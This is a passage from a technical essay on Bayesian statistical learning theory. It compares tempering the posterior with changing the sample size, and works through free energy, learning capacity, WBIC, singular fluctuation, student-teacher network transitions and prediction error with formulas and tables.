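At n = N₀, C is a quarter of its final value because the prior still determines much of the answer. If the mean has to be a whole number, C falls to zero once the posterior is much narrower than the gap between whole numbers, because there is nothing left to learn. Singularity also lowers C. For a mixture of two exponential decays with three free parameters and 100 observations, LaMont and Wiggins found that C was 1.5, or d/2, when the data came from an even mixture with well-separated rates, and 0.61 when they came from a single decay.

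They also discuss Watanabe's choice of β, which behaves similarly to n in large samples. It has practical advantages because β is continuous, so one can take true derivatives, whereas n changes in steps of one. They prefer n because only β = 1 corresponds to ordinary Bayesian inference, and because the average energy associated with β does not measure predictive performance. The second reason matters most for anyone who wants to substitute one for the other.

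### Measuring learning capacity by retraining

The definition of C allows it to be estimated without tempering, by training on datasets of different sizes and measuring how fast the held-out loss falls. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, did this for several kinds of network. At each sample size they drew four datasets, split each into five folds, and trained five networks from different random starts for each held-out fold, or 100 networks per size. The image tasks used 14 sizes, from 200 to 50,000. They then fitted a smooth curve to the average held-out loss and differentiated it.

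| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | MNIST, odd or even digit | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.8% |
| LeNet | MNIST, odd or even digit | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.5% |
| All-CNN | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 1.7% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 1.9% |
| Recurrent network | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 0.04% |
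| LSTM | WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 0.1% |

A regular model would score 50% in the last column, so all of these percentages are very low. The capacity also depends on the task. The same one-hidden-layer network had a capacity of 1,117 on synthetic inputs that varied in many directions and 70 on inputs that varied in only a few.

The error bars on the MNIST capacity estimates are almost as large as the estimates. This is hard to avoid, because a capacity of 609 at n = 50,000 accounts for only about 0.012 of the loss, and the loss was uncertain by 0.01. Chen and colleagues also report that the capacity levels off at both small and large n, like the freezing in LaMont and Wiggins's examples. Their main fitting method assumes an S-shaped curve, which partly accounts for the leveling off, although a polynomial fit gave similar estimates. They also drew the datasets with replacement.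 If they then split the samples into folds at random, more than half the held-out CIFAR-10 images at n = 50,000 had a copy in the training set, which would make the held-out loss too low.

The evidence that a lower capacity indicates a better network is weaker. Across architectures, the rank correlation between capacity and held-out loss was 0.40 on MNIST, 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and about zero on WikiText-2. Of the two CIFAR-10 networks, the wide ResNet had both the higher capacity and the lower loss at the largest size.

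The networks were trained in the ordinary way rather than sampled from a posterior, so the figures in the table are not straightforward estimates of λ. When Chen and colleagues used Langevin sampling on a growing dataset instead, the capacities were much larger, though still a tiny fraction of the number of weights. The table does show that networks trained on real subsamples improve with n as if they had far fewer parameters than they do, and this evidence doesn't depend on any analogy. In a footnote, Chen and colleagues call the identification of n with inverse temperature "just a pattern matching exercise", and point out that the factor n in the exponent comes from writing the total loss as n times an average.

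### Two routes to the same free energy

The algebra in the footnote is correct, but temperature and dataset size have a more substantial connection. Cooling the posterior and adding examples are two ways to build up the free energy of a dataset, and both give the same total.

To cool, start from the prior at β = 0 and raise β to 1 with all n examples present throughout. The derivative of F_n(β) is n times the average training loss under the tempered posterior, which we can write as ⟨L_n⟩_β. Since F_n(0) = 0,

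$$F_n(1)=\int_0^1 n\,\langle L_n\rangle_\beta\,d\beta.$$

To add examples, start from the prior with no data and bring them in one at a time at β = 1. Each new example raises the free energy by the loss in predicting it from those already seen:

$$F_n(1)=\sum_{k=1}^n -\log p(y_k\mid y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}).$$

Both identities hold exactly for every dataset and every model, singular or not. The first follows from calculus and the second from the chain rule of probability.

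Excess loss here means loss minus that of w₀, averaged over datasets. In a regular model that matches the data source, the tempered posterior's total excess training loss is about (d/2)(1/β − 1). The 1/β comes from the posterior's width, and the −1 arises because its center has fitted the noise. Integrating over β from N₀/n, below which the prior takes over, to 1 gives (d/2) log n plus bounded terms. Summing the excess loss in predicting the kth example, which is about d/(2k), from k = 1 to n also gives this result. For singular models the total is λ log n, which Aoyagi interprets as the divergence between the true distribution of the whole sample and the one the model assigns to it.

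The sums agree, but the things summed do not. Here they are for a single Gaussian mean with n = 100 and a prior worth one observation, averaged over datasets and over true means drawn from that prior:

| Sample size m, effective or real | Excess training loss per example, 100 examples at β = m/100 | Excess loss predicting the next example after m real ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
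| 10 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| 50 | 0.0050 | 0.0097 |
| 99 | 0.00005 | 0.0050 |
| Total over the whole route | 2.31 | 2.31 |

The tempering column starts higher because it averages the losses of individual parameters, while a Bayesian prediction averages over parameters first, which gives a lower loss. The column ends lower because it measures fit to data that the posterior has already used. At β = 0.99, a typical draw from the posterior fits the 100 examples about as well as the true mean does, whereas a Bayesian prediction of the hundredth example after 99 real ones still has some excess loss relative to the true mean.

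This is essentially LaMont and Wiggins's objection to β. Watanabe (2018), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, notes that the leave-one-out loss on n examples has the same average as the loss on new data after training on n − 1. Removing one real example therefore estimates prediction error, while lowering β slightly does not. Chen and colleagues describe U in one place as the average loss of weights drawn from the posterior, and elsewhere as the test loss. The first description fits a change of temperature and the second a change of sample size. They measured held-out loss, so the slip doesn't affect their numbers.

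### One temperature in place of many

Computing a free energy by cooling the posterior normally requires sampling at many temperatures, but Watanabe's *widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (WBIC) requires sampling at only one.

The average training loss falls steadily as β rises, and the free energy is its average over all β between 0 and 1 (times n). There must therefore be exactly one temperature β* at which the two are equal. To find it, compare the leading terms. The free energy is about nL_n(w₀) + λ log n, and at small β the average of nL_n(w) under the tempered posterior is about nL_n(w₀) + λ/β. These match when

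$$\beta=\frac{1}{\log n},$$

and λ drops out, so the method works without knowing it. WBIC is simply the average of nL_n(w) at that temperature. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) presents the saving in computation as the method's main attraction.

For 1,000 examples, β is 0.145 and the effective sample size is 145. For a million examples, the effective sample size is about 72,000. WBIC estimates the free energy of the full dataset at β = 1. It uses the warm posterior because, as β rises from 0 to 1, this is where the average loss equals that free energy. It does not use the warm posterior to imitate a smaller dataset, so the lack of fresh sampling noise does no harm.

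Watanabe shows that in singular models, noise in the dataset can cause an error in WBIC of order √(λ log n), which is smaller than the λ log n term but unbounded. This error vanishes in regular models. When θ is above 1, WBIC also lacks the log log n term, so it overestimates the free energy on average. The discrepancy is visible in the expansions that *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) compares.

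One can estimate λ itself by using two or more temperatures near 1/log n, since the average of nL_n(w) rises linearly with 1/β, with slope λ. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) used five temperatures to do this for small neural networks.

### Bounded terms that grow with the model

All these agreements hold up to terms that stay bounded as n grows, but these terms can be proportional to the number of parameters, in which case they are not small for a large model.

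The largest one for the exchange comes from fitting noise. In a regular model that matches the source, the best fit to n examples has a total training loss below that of w₀ by d/2 on average, whatever n is. Tempering multiplies this gain by β, but a real dataset of m = nβ examples would have the full d/2. After subtracting the loss of w₀ from each, the tempered free energy therefore differs from the real one by

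$$\frac d2(1-\beta).$$

If 10,000 examples at β = 0.1 stand in for 1,000, the tempered free energy is too high by 0.45 per parameter. The leading term is ½ log 1,000, or 3.45, so the error is 13%, which may be acceptable. If 1,000 examples at β = 10 stand in for 10,000, the tempered free energy is too low by 4.5 per parameter, while the leading term is only ½ log 10,000, or 4.6. The overcounted fit to noise then cancels nearly the whole penalty for having parameters. For any fixed β, the logarithmic term eventually dominates as the dataset grows, but for a cold posterior this can require an enormous dataset.

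Absolute errors matter more than percentages when free energies are used to choose between models, because the odds depend on the exponential of the difference. If two regular models contain the truth and one has 100 more parameters, an error of 0.45 per parameter multiplies the odds by e^45, always in favor of the smaller model when β is below 1. Comparing each free energy with the loss of its own fitted parameter instead of w₀ avoids this error, since the penalty (d/2) log(nβ) is then the same on both routes, but the resulting quantity no longer determines the choice between the models. In singular models, Watanabe advises against replacing w₀ with the fitted parameter, because the gap between their training losses is much larger than d/2.

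The prior contributes another bounded term. In LaMont and Wiggins's notation, the regular free energy contains (d/2) log(n/N₀), so a vague prior, with small N₀, adds a constant for every parameter. This term doesn't affect the exchange between n and β, because it is the same for tempered and real data, but WBIC omits it. For 1,000 observations of a Gaussian mean, with a prior equivalent to a hundredth of an observation, the free energy exceeds the loss of w₀ by 5.76 on average, while WBIC exceeds it by only 2.95. With 100 such means, WBIC falls short of the free energy by 280, and increasing n does not reduce this gap.

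### Heat capacity and singular fluctuation

The second derivative of the free energy raises the same issue in a less obvious form. Plummer (2026), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, proposes a thermodynamic meaning for the *singular fluctuation* ν, the other constant besides λ in Watanabe's theory, which enters the formulas for prediction error. Its definition starts from the variance, under the tempered posterior, of the log-likelihood of each single example:

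$$\nu(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}_\beta\big(\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\big)\Big]\quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

Plummer claims that ν at β = 1 is exactly half the curvature of the free energy in β, and hence the analogue of specific heat. The curvature is, up to sign, the variance of the *total* log-likelihood. The proof equates this variance with the sum of the single-example variances, which would be correct if the examples' log-likelihoods were uncorrelated under the posterior, but they are correlated because they all depend on the same w.

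Estimating a Gaussian mean shows how much the sum of the per-example variances can differ from the variance of the total log-likelihood. At β = 1 the posterior has variance 1/n, and moving w a little raises the log-likelihood of the examples on one side and lowers it on the other. Each example's log-likelihood has variance of about 1/n, so the variances sum to about 1. In the total log-likelihood, the opposite changes cancel exactly and leave a quadratic term with variance 1/2. For d parameters, the sum of the variances is d and the variance of the sum is d/2. *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) gives the expected sum of the variances as 2ν/β in general, which makes ν equal to d/2 here. Plummer's identity would make ν equal to d/4, which conflicts with the paper's statement that ν tends to d/2 in regular models.

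The correct relation was already in the literature. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, reports Watanabe's result that the variance of the total at β = 1 tends on average to λ + ν′(1), where ν′ is the derivative of ν with respect to β. At other temperatures, differentiating the formula for average training loss gives

$$\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(nL_n)\;\to\;\lambda+\beta^2\nu'(\beta)\quad\text{on average}.$$

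The left side is the usual physical heat capacity. So heat capacity, measured by changing the temperature, is mostly λ, with a correction from how ν changes, while learning capacity, measured by changing the sample size, is λ alone. The two agree in regular models because ν is constant. In singular models they agree only when β is small, and Imai uses this to estimate λ from the variance at β = 1/log n.

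Imai tested the estimate on a mixture of two Gaussians fitted to data from a single Gaussian, a case where λ is exactly 0.75. Over 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 points, the estimate averaged 0.764 at β = 1/log n and 0.786 at β = 1. The averages differed little here, but the estimates at β = 1 were spread twice as widely.

In a companion paper, *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, Plummer distinguishes the two variances but still interprets ν as free-energy curvature. He calls the variance of the total log-likelihood a heat capacity and the sum of variances a measure of predictive complexity. The wider framework does not need the curvature interpretation. It tracks a structural feature of the model, such as the number of active hidden units, as β changes, and defines the feature's *susceptibility* as β times its posterior variance. The rate at which the feature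 changes with β is at most the product of its posterior standard deviation and that of the total log-likelihood, so a rapid change requires at least one of the two to vary widely. Plummer found peaks in susceptibility in a Gaussian mixture, a low-rank regression and a network with ten hidden units. All three experiments changed only the temperature, so they don't show whether real datasets of different sizes would produce the same peaks.

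The singular fluctuation does have a simple role in the exchange between temperature and data. Since the average total training loss exceeds that of w₀ by λ/β − ν(β), integrating over β gives the gap between the tempered free energy and that of a real dataset of size nβ, again after subtracting the loss of w₀:

$$\int_\beta^1\nu(b)\,db.$$

When ν = d/2, this equals the (d/2)(1 − β) found above. In a singular model, the agreement at leading order depends on λ and the error depends on ν, and the number of weights determines neither λ nor ν.

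## Large networks and the high-temperature limit

The errors just described grow with the number of parameters d, so they matter most for large networks, which often have few examples per weight. Physicists of learning let the network and the dataset grow together. They hold fixed the number of examples per adjustable weight,

$$\alpha=\frac nd,$$

and calculate the free energy per weight. They then let β go to zero and n/d go to infinity, with αβ fixed. This is the *high-temperature limit* of Seung and colleagues, and in it the exchange between temperature and data becomes exact in one particular sense. Take two tempered posteriors for a regular model with the same effective sample size, one at β = 0.01 and the other at β = 0.001. By the formula (d/2)(1 − β), their free energies differ by only 0.0045 per parameter, whereas each differs by about 0.5 per parameter from that of a real dataset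 of the same effective size. Very warm posteriors are therefore interchangeable with each other, but not with an ordinary posterior at β = 1.

### Averaging before or after the logarithm

The normalizing constant Z of the posterior depends on the examples in the dataset. To describe a typical dataset, one averages log Z over datasets, which physicists call the *quenched* average. The *annealed* average, log E[Z], takes the logarithm after averaging. It is much easier to compute, because the n examples are independent and each contributes the same factor to E[Z]. But it can be misleading, because a few unusual datasets with very large Z can dominate it.

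The two averages agree in the high-temperature limit because the noise in the exponent has the coefficient β√n, or √(βm), which vanishes when β goes to zero with m = nβ fixed. A short argument makes this precise. Suppose that the loss on a single example always lies in an interval of length c. Then

$$\log\!\int\!\varphi\,e^{-mL}\,dw\;\le\;\mathbb E[\log Z]\;\le\;\log\mathbb E[Z]\;\le\;\log\!\int\!\varphi\,e^{-mL}\,dw+\frac{m\beta c^2}{8}.$$

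The first two inequalities follow from Jensen's inequality, since log Z is convex in the exponent and the logarithm is concave. The third is Hoeffding's bound on the average of an exponential. Per weight, the two averages therefore differ by at most αβ · βc²/8. For a classifier whose loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, at αβ = 5, this bound is 0.06 at β = 0.1 and 0.006 at β = 0.01. Squared error has no upper bound, so this proof doesn't cover it, but the leading correction is again proportional to β.

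In the high-temperature limit, the posterior is φ(w) exp(−mL(w)). Training error and test error are the same, as *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* points out, so overfitting cannot occur. Some recent theory still relies on this limit. *SETOL* (2025), a semi-empirical theory of deep learning, starts from an annealed energy that depends on β in a complicated way and keeps only the first-order term, the average error. How far such results apply to trained networks depends on what happens at lower temperatures.

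### Student and teacher networks

Most exact calculations use a *teacher* network with fixed weights, which labels random inputs, and a *student* network, which learns from those labels. In the simplest case, which Biehl uses as an introduction, both are perceptrons: they output the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs. If R is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, they disagree on a fraction arccos(R)/π of inputs. The volume of weight vectors with overlap R is proportional to (1 − R²)^{d/2}, so the free energy per weight is

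$$\alpha\beta\,\frac{\arccos R}{\pi}-\tfrac12\log(1-R^2).$$

The first term favors students that resemble the teacher, and the second favors the far more numerous students that don't. Minimizing over the single variable R, which replaces the original d unknowns, gives a test error of (1/π) arctan(π/αβ). This is 40% at αβ = 1, 18% at αβ = 5 and 2% at αβ = 50.

Networks with a hidden layer can also change their structure. In a *soft committee machine* the output is the sum of K hidden units, scaled by 1/√K. With little data every student unit resembles all the teacher's units equally, so the units are interchangeable. With enough data each student unit takes on the role of one particular teacher unit, which physicists call *specialization*. Let Δ be the extra overlap of a student unit with its own teacher unit. For ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise)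 and a large hidden layer, the test error, measured as half the mean squared difference from the teacher, is about

$$0.091-\frac{\Delta^2}{4\pi}$$

when Δ is small. The logarithm of the volume of such students, per weight, falls by Δ²/2. The free energy per weight is therefore a constant plus

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{2}\Big(1-\frac{\alpha\beta}{2\pi}\Big).$$

Below αβ = 2π, or about 6.28, the free energy has its minimum at Δ = 0. Above this threshold, specialization lowers the free energy, and Δ grows continuously from zero. *Hidden Unit Specialization* gives the same threshold for large hidden layers and similar values for small ones (6.1 for two units and 6.2 for ten). Its α already includes the factor β, so it corresponds to αβ here.

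### Cooling reaches a floor

In this limit, halving β and doubling the dataset leaves the transition where it was. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, calculated the quenched average at every temperature, so their result shows how far the exchange extends. They used the replica method, which obtains the average of log Z from the averages of powers of Z. The transition stays continuous, and it occurs at

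$$\alpha_c=\frac{2\pi}{\beta}+\frac{\pi-2}{2}.$$

| β | Critical α | Critical α if only αβ mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 628.9 | 628.3 |
| 0.1 | 63.4 | 62.8 |
| 1 | 6.85 | 6.28 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| → ∞ | 0.57 | 0 |

Substituting temperature for dataset size is accurate to within 1% at β = 0.1 and 9% at β = 1, but it is wrong by a factor of ten at β = 100. With fewer than 0.57 examples per weight, no amount of cooling produces specialization.

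The formula is easier to interpret when written in terms of temperature: α_c = 2π(T + 0.091). For squared error, T is the variance of the label noise implied by the posterior. The 0.091 is the variance, across posterior draws, of an unspecialized student's output on a typical input. Both variances make a single example less informative about any one student unit, but cooling removes only the first.

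A classifier has a similar floor for a simpler reason. If a student errs on a fraction ε of inputs, the average factor that one example contributes to its weight in Z is

$$1-\varepsilon\,(1-e^{-\beta}).$$

In the annealed calculation, each of the n examples multiplies the weight of a student with error rate ε by 1 − ε(1 − e^{−β}) on average. For small β this factor is about 1 − βε, so the effective number of examples is nβ. For large β it approaches 1 − ε, because an example can at most eliminate the students that get it wrong. For students with small ε, the effective number is about n(1 − e^{−β}), which is 0.63n at β = 1 and never exceeds n. Away from high temperature, the annealed calculation is only an approximation. *Exploring the Function Space of Deep-Learning Machines* (2017) uses its zero-temperature limit, (1 − ε)^n, to follow deep networks as they learn. According to the paper,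 the approximation should be qualitatively right when there are many examples per weight, provided that the student can represent the rule.

Far above the transition, cooling reduces the test error just as extra data would. Afanah and Rosenow find an error of 1/(2αβ) for large α at any fixed β. But the teacher's labels contain no noise, so every example is consistent with the teacher's weights. The posterior is therefore centered on those weights whatever the sample, unlike the posterior for a Gaussian mean. This makes a noiseless teacher a lenient test of whether cooling can stand in for data.

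The low-temperature values are also less certain than the high-temperature ones, because Afanah and Rosenow assumed *replica symmetry* and did not check whether the resulting solution is stable. Replica symmetry means roughly that the posterior does not split into many separate clusters beyond those related by swapping hidden units.

### A different transition for sigmoidal units

The activation function changes the kind of transition. *Hidden Unit Specialization* compares ReLU units with S-shaped ones in the high-temperature limit. With two sigmoidal units specialization is still continuous, at αβ = 23.7. With three or more it is discontinuous, and several thresholds replace the single one. For five units:

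- At αβ = 44.3 a specialized solution first appears as a local minimum of the free energy, with a large overlap from the start.
- At 46.6 it becomes the global minimum.
- At 62.8 the unspecialized minimum disappears, but a poor solution takes its place, in which each student unit resembles its own teacher unit less than the others. This solution persists however much data there is.

For very large hidden layers, the specialized solution appears at about 61 and becomes the global minimum at about 69, while the unspecialized solution never disappears on this scale. The numbers for the two activations aren't comparable, because rescaling the activation changes them. ReLU networks also have a second solution, but in large hidden layers it is exactly as good as the first.

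Simulations at β = 1 used networks with 50 inputs and four hidden units, with starting weights that slightly favored one solution or the other. For both activations, the runs settled into the competing states that the theory predicts, and the gap in test error between these states was much larger for sigmoidal units. The theory is therefore qualitatively right at β = 1 even for a small network. However, training error was consistently below test error, which cannot happen in the high-temperature limit.

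### Rules the student cannot represent

Seung and colleagues compared the high-temperature limit with the full replica theory of perceptrons. The limit approximated the test error very well for *realizable* rules, those that some setting of the student's weights reproduces exactly, but for unrealizable rules it generally gave the wrong shape for the learning curve. They also found that lowering the temperature can raise the test error for unrealizable rules, which would be unexpected if cooling were equivalent to collecting more data.

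Sporre's *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks* gives a case where whether a transition occurs at all depends on the temperature. The student is a perceptron with weights of ±1, and the teacher is a similar perceptron with extra inputs that the student doesn't receive. For the student, these missing inputs are equivalent to Gaussian noise in the teacher's weighted sum. The student's test error drops suddenly at some dataset size if it receives nearly all the inputs, but improves gradually if it receives fewer.

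In the high-temperature limit, the sudden drop occurs if the student receives more than about 93% of the teacher's inputs. At low temperature, where Sporre allows for some splitting of the posterior into clusters, the student needs about 99%. A student with 98% of the inputs therefore learns gradually at low temperature but abruptly at high temperature, and rescaling the dataset size cannot turn one learning curve into the other.

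The noise term accounts for much of this. The loss difference between a student w and the best student w₀ is ±1 where they disagree and the loss of one is higher, and 0 elsewhere, so its variance v(w) is close to the fraction of inputs on which they disagree. When the rule is realizable, w₀ is always right, so every disagreement is an error by w, and v(w) is about equal to the excess error L(w). When the rule is unrealizable, w is right in many of the disagreements, and these mostly cancel in L(w) but not in v(w). For a student with 93% of the inputs:

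| Overlap of w with w₀ | Inputs on which they disagree | Excess error of w | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 1.1% | 4 |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 0.12% | 12 |

The ratio keeps growing as w approaches w₀, which violates the variance condition in Watanabe's theorem. For a parameter with mL(w) = 1, the noise in the exponent has a standard deviation of √β times the square root of this ratio. When the ratio is 12 and β = 0.1, the standard deviation is 1.1, as large as the signal. The limit still exists, but it describes a posterior well only at much higher temperatures.

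### Random labels and αβ²

Labels chosen by coin flips are the extreme case of an unrealizable rule. Every student then has a population error of one half, so the signal nβL(w) is the same for all w and cancels out of the posterior, leaving only the noise to distinguish one student from another.

The number of errors that a student makes on n random labels deviates from n/2 by about √n/2. Among the exponentially many distinguishable students, those with the fewest errors fall below n/2 by an amount of order √(nd). This raises their log weight in the posterior by order β√(nd), which equals d√(αβ²) with α = n/d. Restricting the posterior to these students reduces its log volume by order d. Memorization therefore begins to offset the loss of volume when αβ² is of order one, even if β is small.

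Györgyi, in *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem*, does the full calculation for a perceptron. In the free energy, the term proportional to αβ is a constant, and everything that depends on the weights depends on αβ². A footnote credits Manfred Opper with observing that the problem is equivalent to a vector in a random Gaussian landscape, which is what the exponent becomes when only sampling noise remains. The posterior is a single cluster when αβ² is small and breaks up into many when it is large. For a perceptron that only has to get the sign right, the change occurs at αβ² ≈ 37 according to Györgyi's stability condition. That takes about 3,700 examples per weight at β = 0.1 and 370,000 at β = 0.01. The number of examples grows a hundredfold, whereas the usual exchange between β and dataset size would predict a tenfold increase.

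When αβ is fixed instead, as in the usual high-temperature limit, αβ² goes to zero with β and there is no memorization. A perceptron with fewer than two examples per weight can typically fit random labels perfectly, but a posterior at very high temperature with αβ = 1 gets almost exactly half of them wrong. Such a posterior would be a poor guide to a small dataset with many mislabeled examples, where memorization is the main risk.

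### Gaussian processes and the number of directions

A different limit keeps the training set fixed while the hidden layers widen. Ariosto (2024) explains in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* that the network then approaches a *Gaussian process*, a prior over functions in which the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Ariosto warns that the approximation is less reliable when layer width is close to the number of training examples, as it usually is in state-of-the-art networks. But the posterior in this limit has an explicit formula, so the effect of temperature is easy to follow.

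Let k(x, x′) be the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs, K the n-by-n matrix of these covariances for the training inputs, and k_x the vector of covariances between a new input x and the training inputs. With label noise of variance σ², tempering replaces σ² by Tσ², and the posterior variance of the function at x is

$$k(x,x)-k_x^{\top}(K+T\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_x.$$

At T = 0 the function passes through the labels exactly (assuming K is invertible). Any function that is zero at all n training inputs can still be added without affecting the fit. If κ₁, …, κ_n are the eigenvalues of K, the number of directions in function space that the data constrain is effectively

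$$\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\kappa_i}{\kappa_i+T\sigma^2},$$

which never exceeds n at any temperature. Real examples add new inputs and can constrain new directions.

The effect is large even in a linear model. Take 1,000 independent input features of unit variance, noise variance 1, and a prior under which the output also has a variance of about 1. For random training inputs, standard results on random matrices give the share of prior variance left at a typical new input:

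| Data | Effective sample size | Prior variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, β = 1 | 100 | 95% |
| 10,000 examples, β = 0.01 | 100 | 91% |
| 100,000 examples, β = 0.001 | 100 | 91% |
| 10,000 examples, β = 1 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 100 examples, β = 100 | 10,000 | 90% |

The cold posterior in the last row fails badly because it has almost no variance in its 100 directions and still has the full prior variance in the other 900. The two very warm posteriors agree with each other, as expected in the high-temperature limit, but not with the posterior from 100 real examples. They reduce the variance by about 9% in every direction, whereas 100 real examples halve it in 100 directions and leave it unchanged in the rest. Labels don't enter the variance formula, so all of these differences come from which inputs are in the sample.

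### Temperature in variational approximations

Computing the exact posterior of a wide network usually takes too much computation, so many practitioners use *mean-field variational inference*, which approximates the posterior with the closest distribution in which the weights are independent Gaussians. In wide networks this approximation tends to revert to the prior regardless of the data, and a common remedy is to lower the temperature as the width grows.

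In October 2026, Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, worked out what this remedy does for linear networks with one hidden layer. They fix the dataset, let the number of hidden units H go to infinity, and set T = τ/H^c for positive constants τ and c:

| Temperature | Mean prediction | Variance of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| c < 1/2 | zero, as in the prior | as in the prior |
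| c = 1/2, τ below a threshold | between zero and least squares | as in the prior |
| 1/2 < c < 1 | least squares | as in the prior |
| c = 1 | least squares | between zero and the prior value |
| c > 1 | least squares | zero |

The mean and the variance respond to the data at different temperatures because the network represents them differently. The best approximation puts all of the mean prediction into a single hidden unit. The penalty for moving that unit's weights away from the prior grows like √H and is multiplied by T, so the data can outweigh it once T falls to about 1/√H. The variance comes from all H units, each contributing about 1/H. The data affect each unit's variance only through the ratio 1/(HT), so they have almost no effect on the variance until T falls to about 1/H.

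For c between 1/2 and 1, the posterior therefore has the mean that unlimited data at the same inputs would give but the variance that no data would give, so no single effective sample size describes it. This mismatch comes from the approximation, since the exact infinite-width posterior converges to the least-squares prediction with zero variance whenever T goes to zero.

Zhang and Randrianarisoa checked the theory on 40 examples with two input features, at widths up to 2²⁸. At their test input, the exact infinite-width posterior at β = 1 has a mean of 1.03 and a variance of 0.25. With c = 1/2 and τ chosen to match the mean, the variance stayed near its prior value of 0.5. With c = 1 and τ chosen to match the variance, the mean went to the least-squares value of 2.05. They prove that no schedule of this form recovers both the mean and the variance.

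Harvey and colleagues propose multiplying the likelihood by the number of weights divided by the number of examples, which makes the effective sample size equal to the number of weights. In this model, that corresponds to c = 1. The mean then loses all the shrinkage the prior should provide, and with 40 examples and two features, the variance still exceeds that of the exact posterior.

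## How temperature and sample size change prediction error

The free energy depends on the sample size n and the inverse temperature β mainly through their product, but a model's error on new examples does not. A model predicts far better with a thousand examples at β = 0.01 than with ten at β = 1, although nβ is 10 in both cases. With ten examples, raising β from 1 to 10 makes predictions slightly worse.

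One can predict from a posterior by drawing a single parameter and using its predictions, or by averaging the predictions of all parameters, weighted by the posterior. The *single-draw error* and the *predictive error* are the respective population losses, minus the loss of the best parameter w₀ and averaged over datasets. Watanabe calls them the Gibbs and Bayes generalization errors. The predictive error is never larger than the single-draw error, because the negative logarithm is convex.

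### Watanabe's two formulas

Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, proves that for any fixed β and large n,

$$\text{predictive error}\approx\frac1n\Big[\frac{\lambda-\nu(\beta)}{\beta}+\nu(\beta)\Big],\qquad \text{single-draw error}\approx\frac1n\Big[\frac{\lambda}{\beta}+\nu(\beta)\Big].$$

Here λ is the learning coefficient and ν(β) is the singular fluctuation. The two errors differ by ν(β)/(nβ), which is half the average posterior variance of one example's log-likelihood. Averaging therefore helps most when draws from the posterior give very different log-likelihoods for the same example.

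The remaining ν(β)/n comes from fitting noise, which lowers the training loss and raises the loss on new examples by this amount. The two losses therefore differ by 2ν(β)/n for both kinds of prediction. Watanabe's *widely applicable information criterion* (WAIC) uses this difference to estimate the loss on new examples from the training data alone. It adds up the posterior variances of the examples' log-likelihoods, multiplies the sum by β/n, and adds the result to the training loss.

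A real dataset of nβ examples at β = 1 has a predictive error of λ/(nβ). Subtracting the tempered posterior's error from this leaves

$$\Big(\frac1\beta-1\Big)\frac{\nu(\beta)}{n}.$$

Since ν comes from a variance, it is positive. In large samples, a warm posterior therefore always predicts better than a posterior from a real dataset of its effective size, and a cold one always predicts worse. Using a warm posterior in place of a smaller dataset would be accurate only if ν(β) were much smaller than λ.

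In a regular model that matches the data source, λ and ν(β) both equal d/2 at every temperature. The 1/β terms in the predictive error then cancel, leaving d/(2n) for any β. The single-draw error is (1 + 1/β)d/(2n), so lowering the temperature from β = 1 can at most halve it.

### Center and width in the Gaussian example

For the mean of a unit-variance Gaussian with a flat prior, both errors have exact formulas. As before, the posterior's width is 1/√(nβ) and its center scatters around the true mean by 1/√n. The single-draw error is half the expected squared distance from the true mean, so the two contributions simply add:

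| Data | From the center | From the width | Single-draw error | Predictive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, β = 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.0505 | 0.0027 |
| 10 examples, β = 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0477 |
| 10 examples, β = 10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.0495 |
| 100 examples, β = 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.0050 |

The first two rows have the same effective sample size, and so do the last two. The posteriors in each pair have the same width but different centers. The warm posterior is as wide as one from ten examples, but its center comes from a thousand, so its single-draw error is about half that of the ten-example posterior. The cold posterior is as narrow as one from a hundred examples, but its center comes from only ten, so its single-draw error is 5.5 times that of the hundred-example posterior.

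The discrepancy is larger for the predictive error, because averaging the predictions removes most of the error caused by the posterior's width. The averaged prediction is a Gaussian with variance 1 + 1/(nβ). In the first two rows that variance is 1.1 instead of the correct 1, which adds only 0.0022 to the predictive error. The error in the center adds another 0.0005 with a thousand examples and 0.045 with ten. The thousand examples at β = 0.01 therefore give the same predictive error as about 188 examples at β = 1, and the ten examples at β = 10 give the same predictive error as 9.6 examples at β = 1.

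### Models in which temperature matters more

The cancellation in the predictive error depends on λ and ν being equal. If a regular model can't match the data source, λ is still d/2, but Watanabe gives ν as half the trace of IJ⁻¹, where I is the covariance of the per-example gradient and J the curvature of the population loss. The predictive error is then

$$\frac{1}{2n}\Big[\frac{d-\mathrm{tr}(IJ^{-1})}{\beta}+\mathrm{tr}(IJ^{-1})\Big].$$

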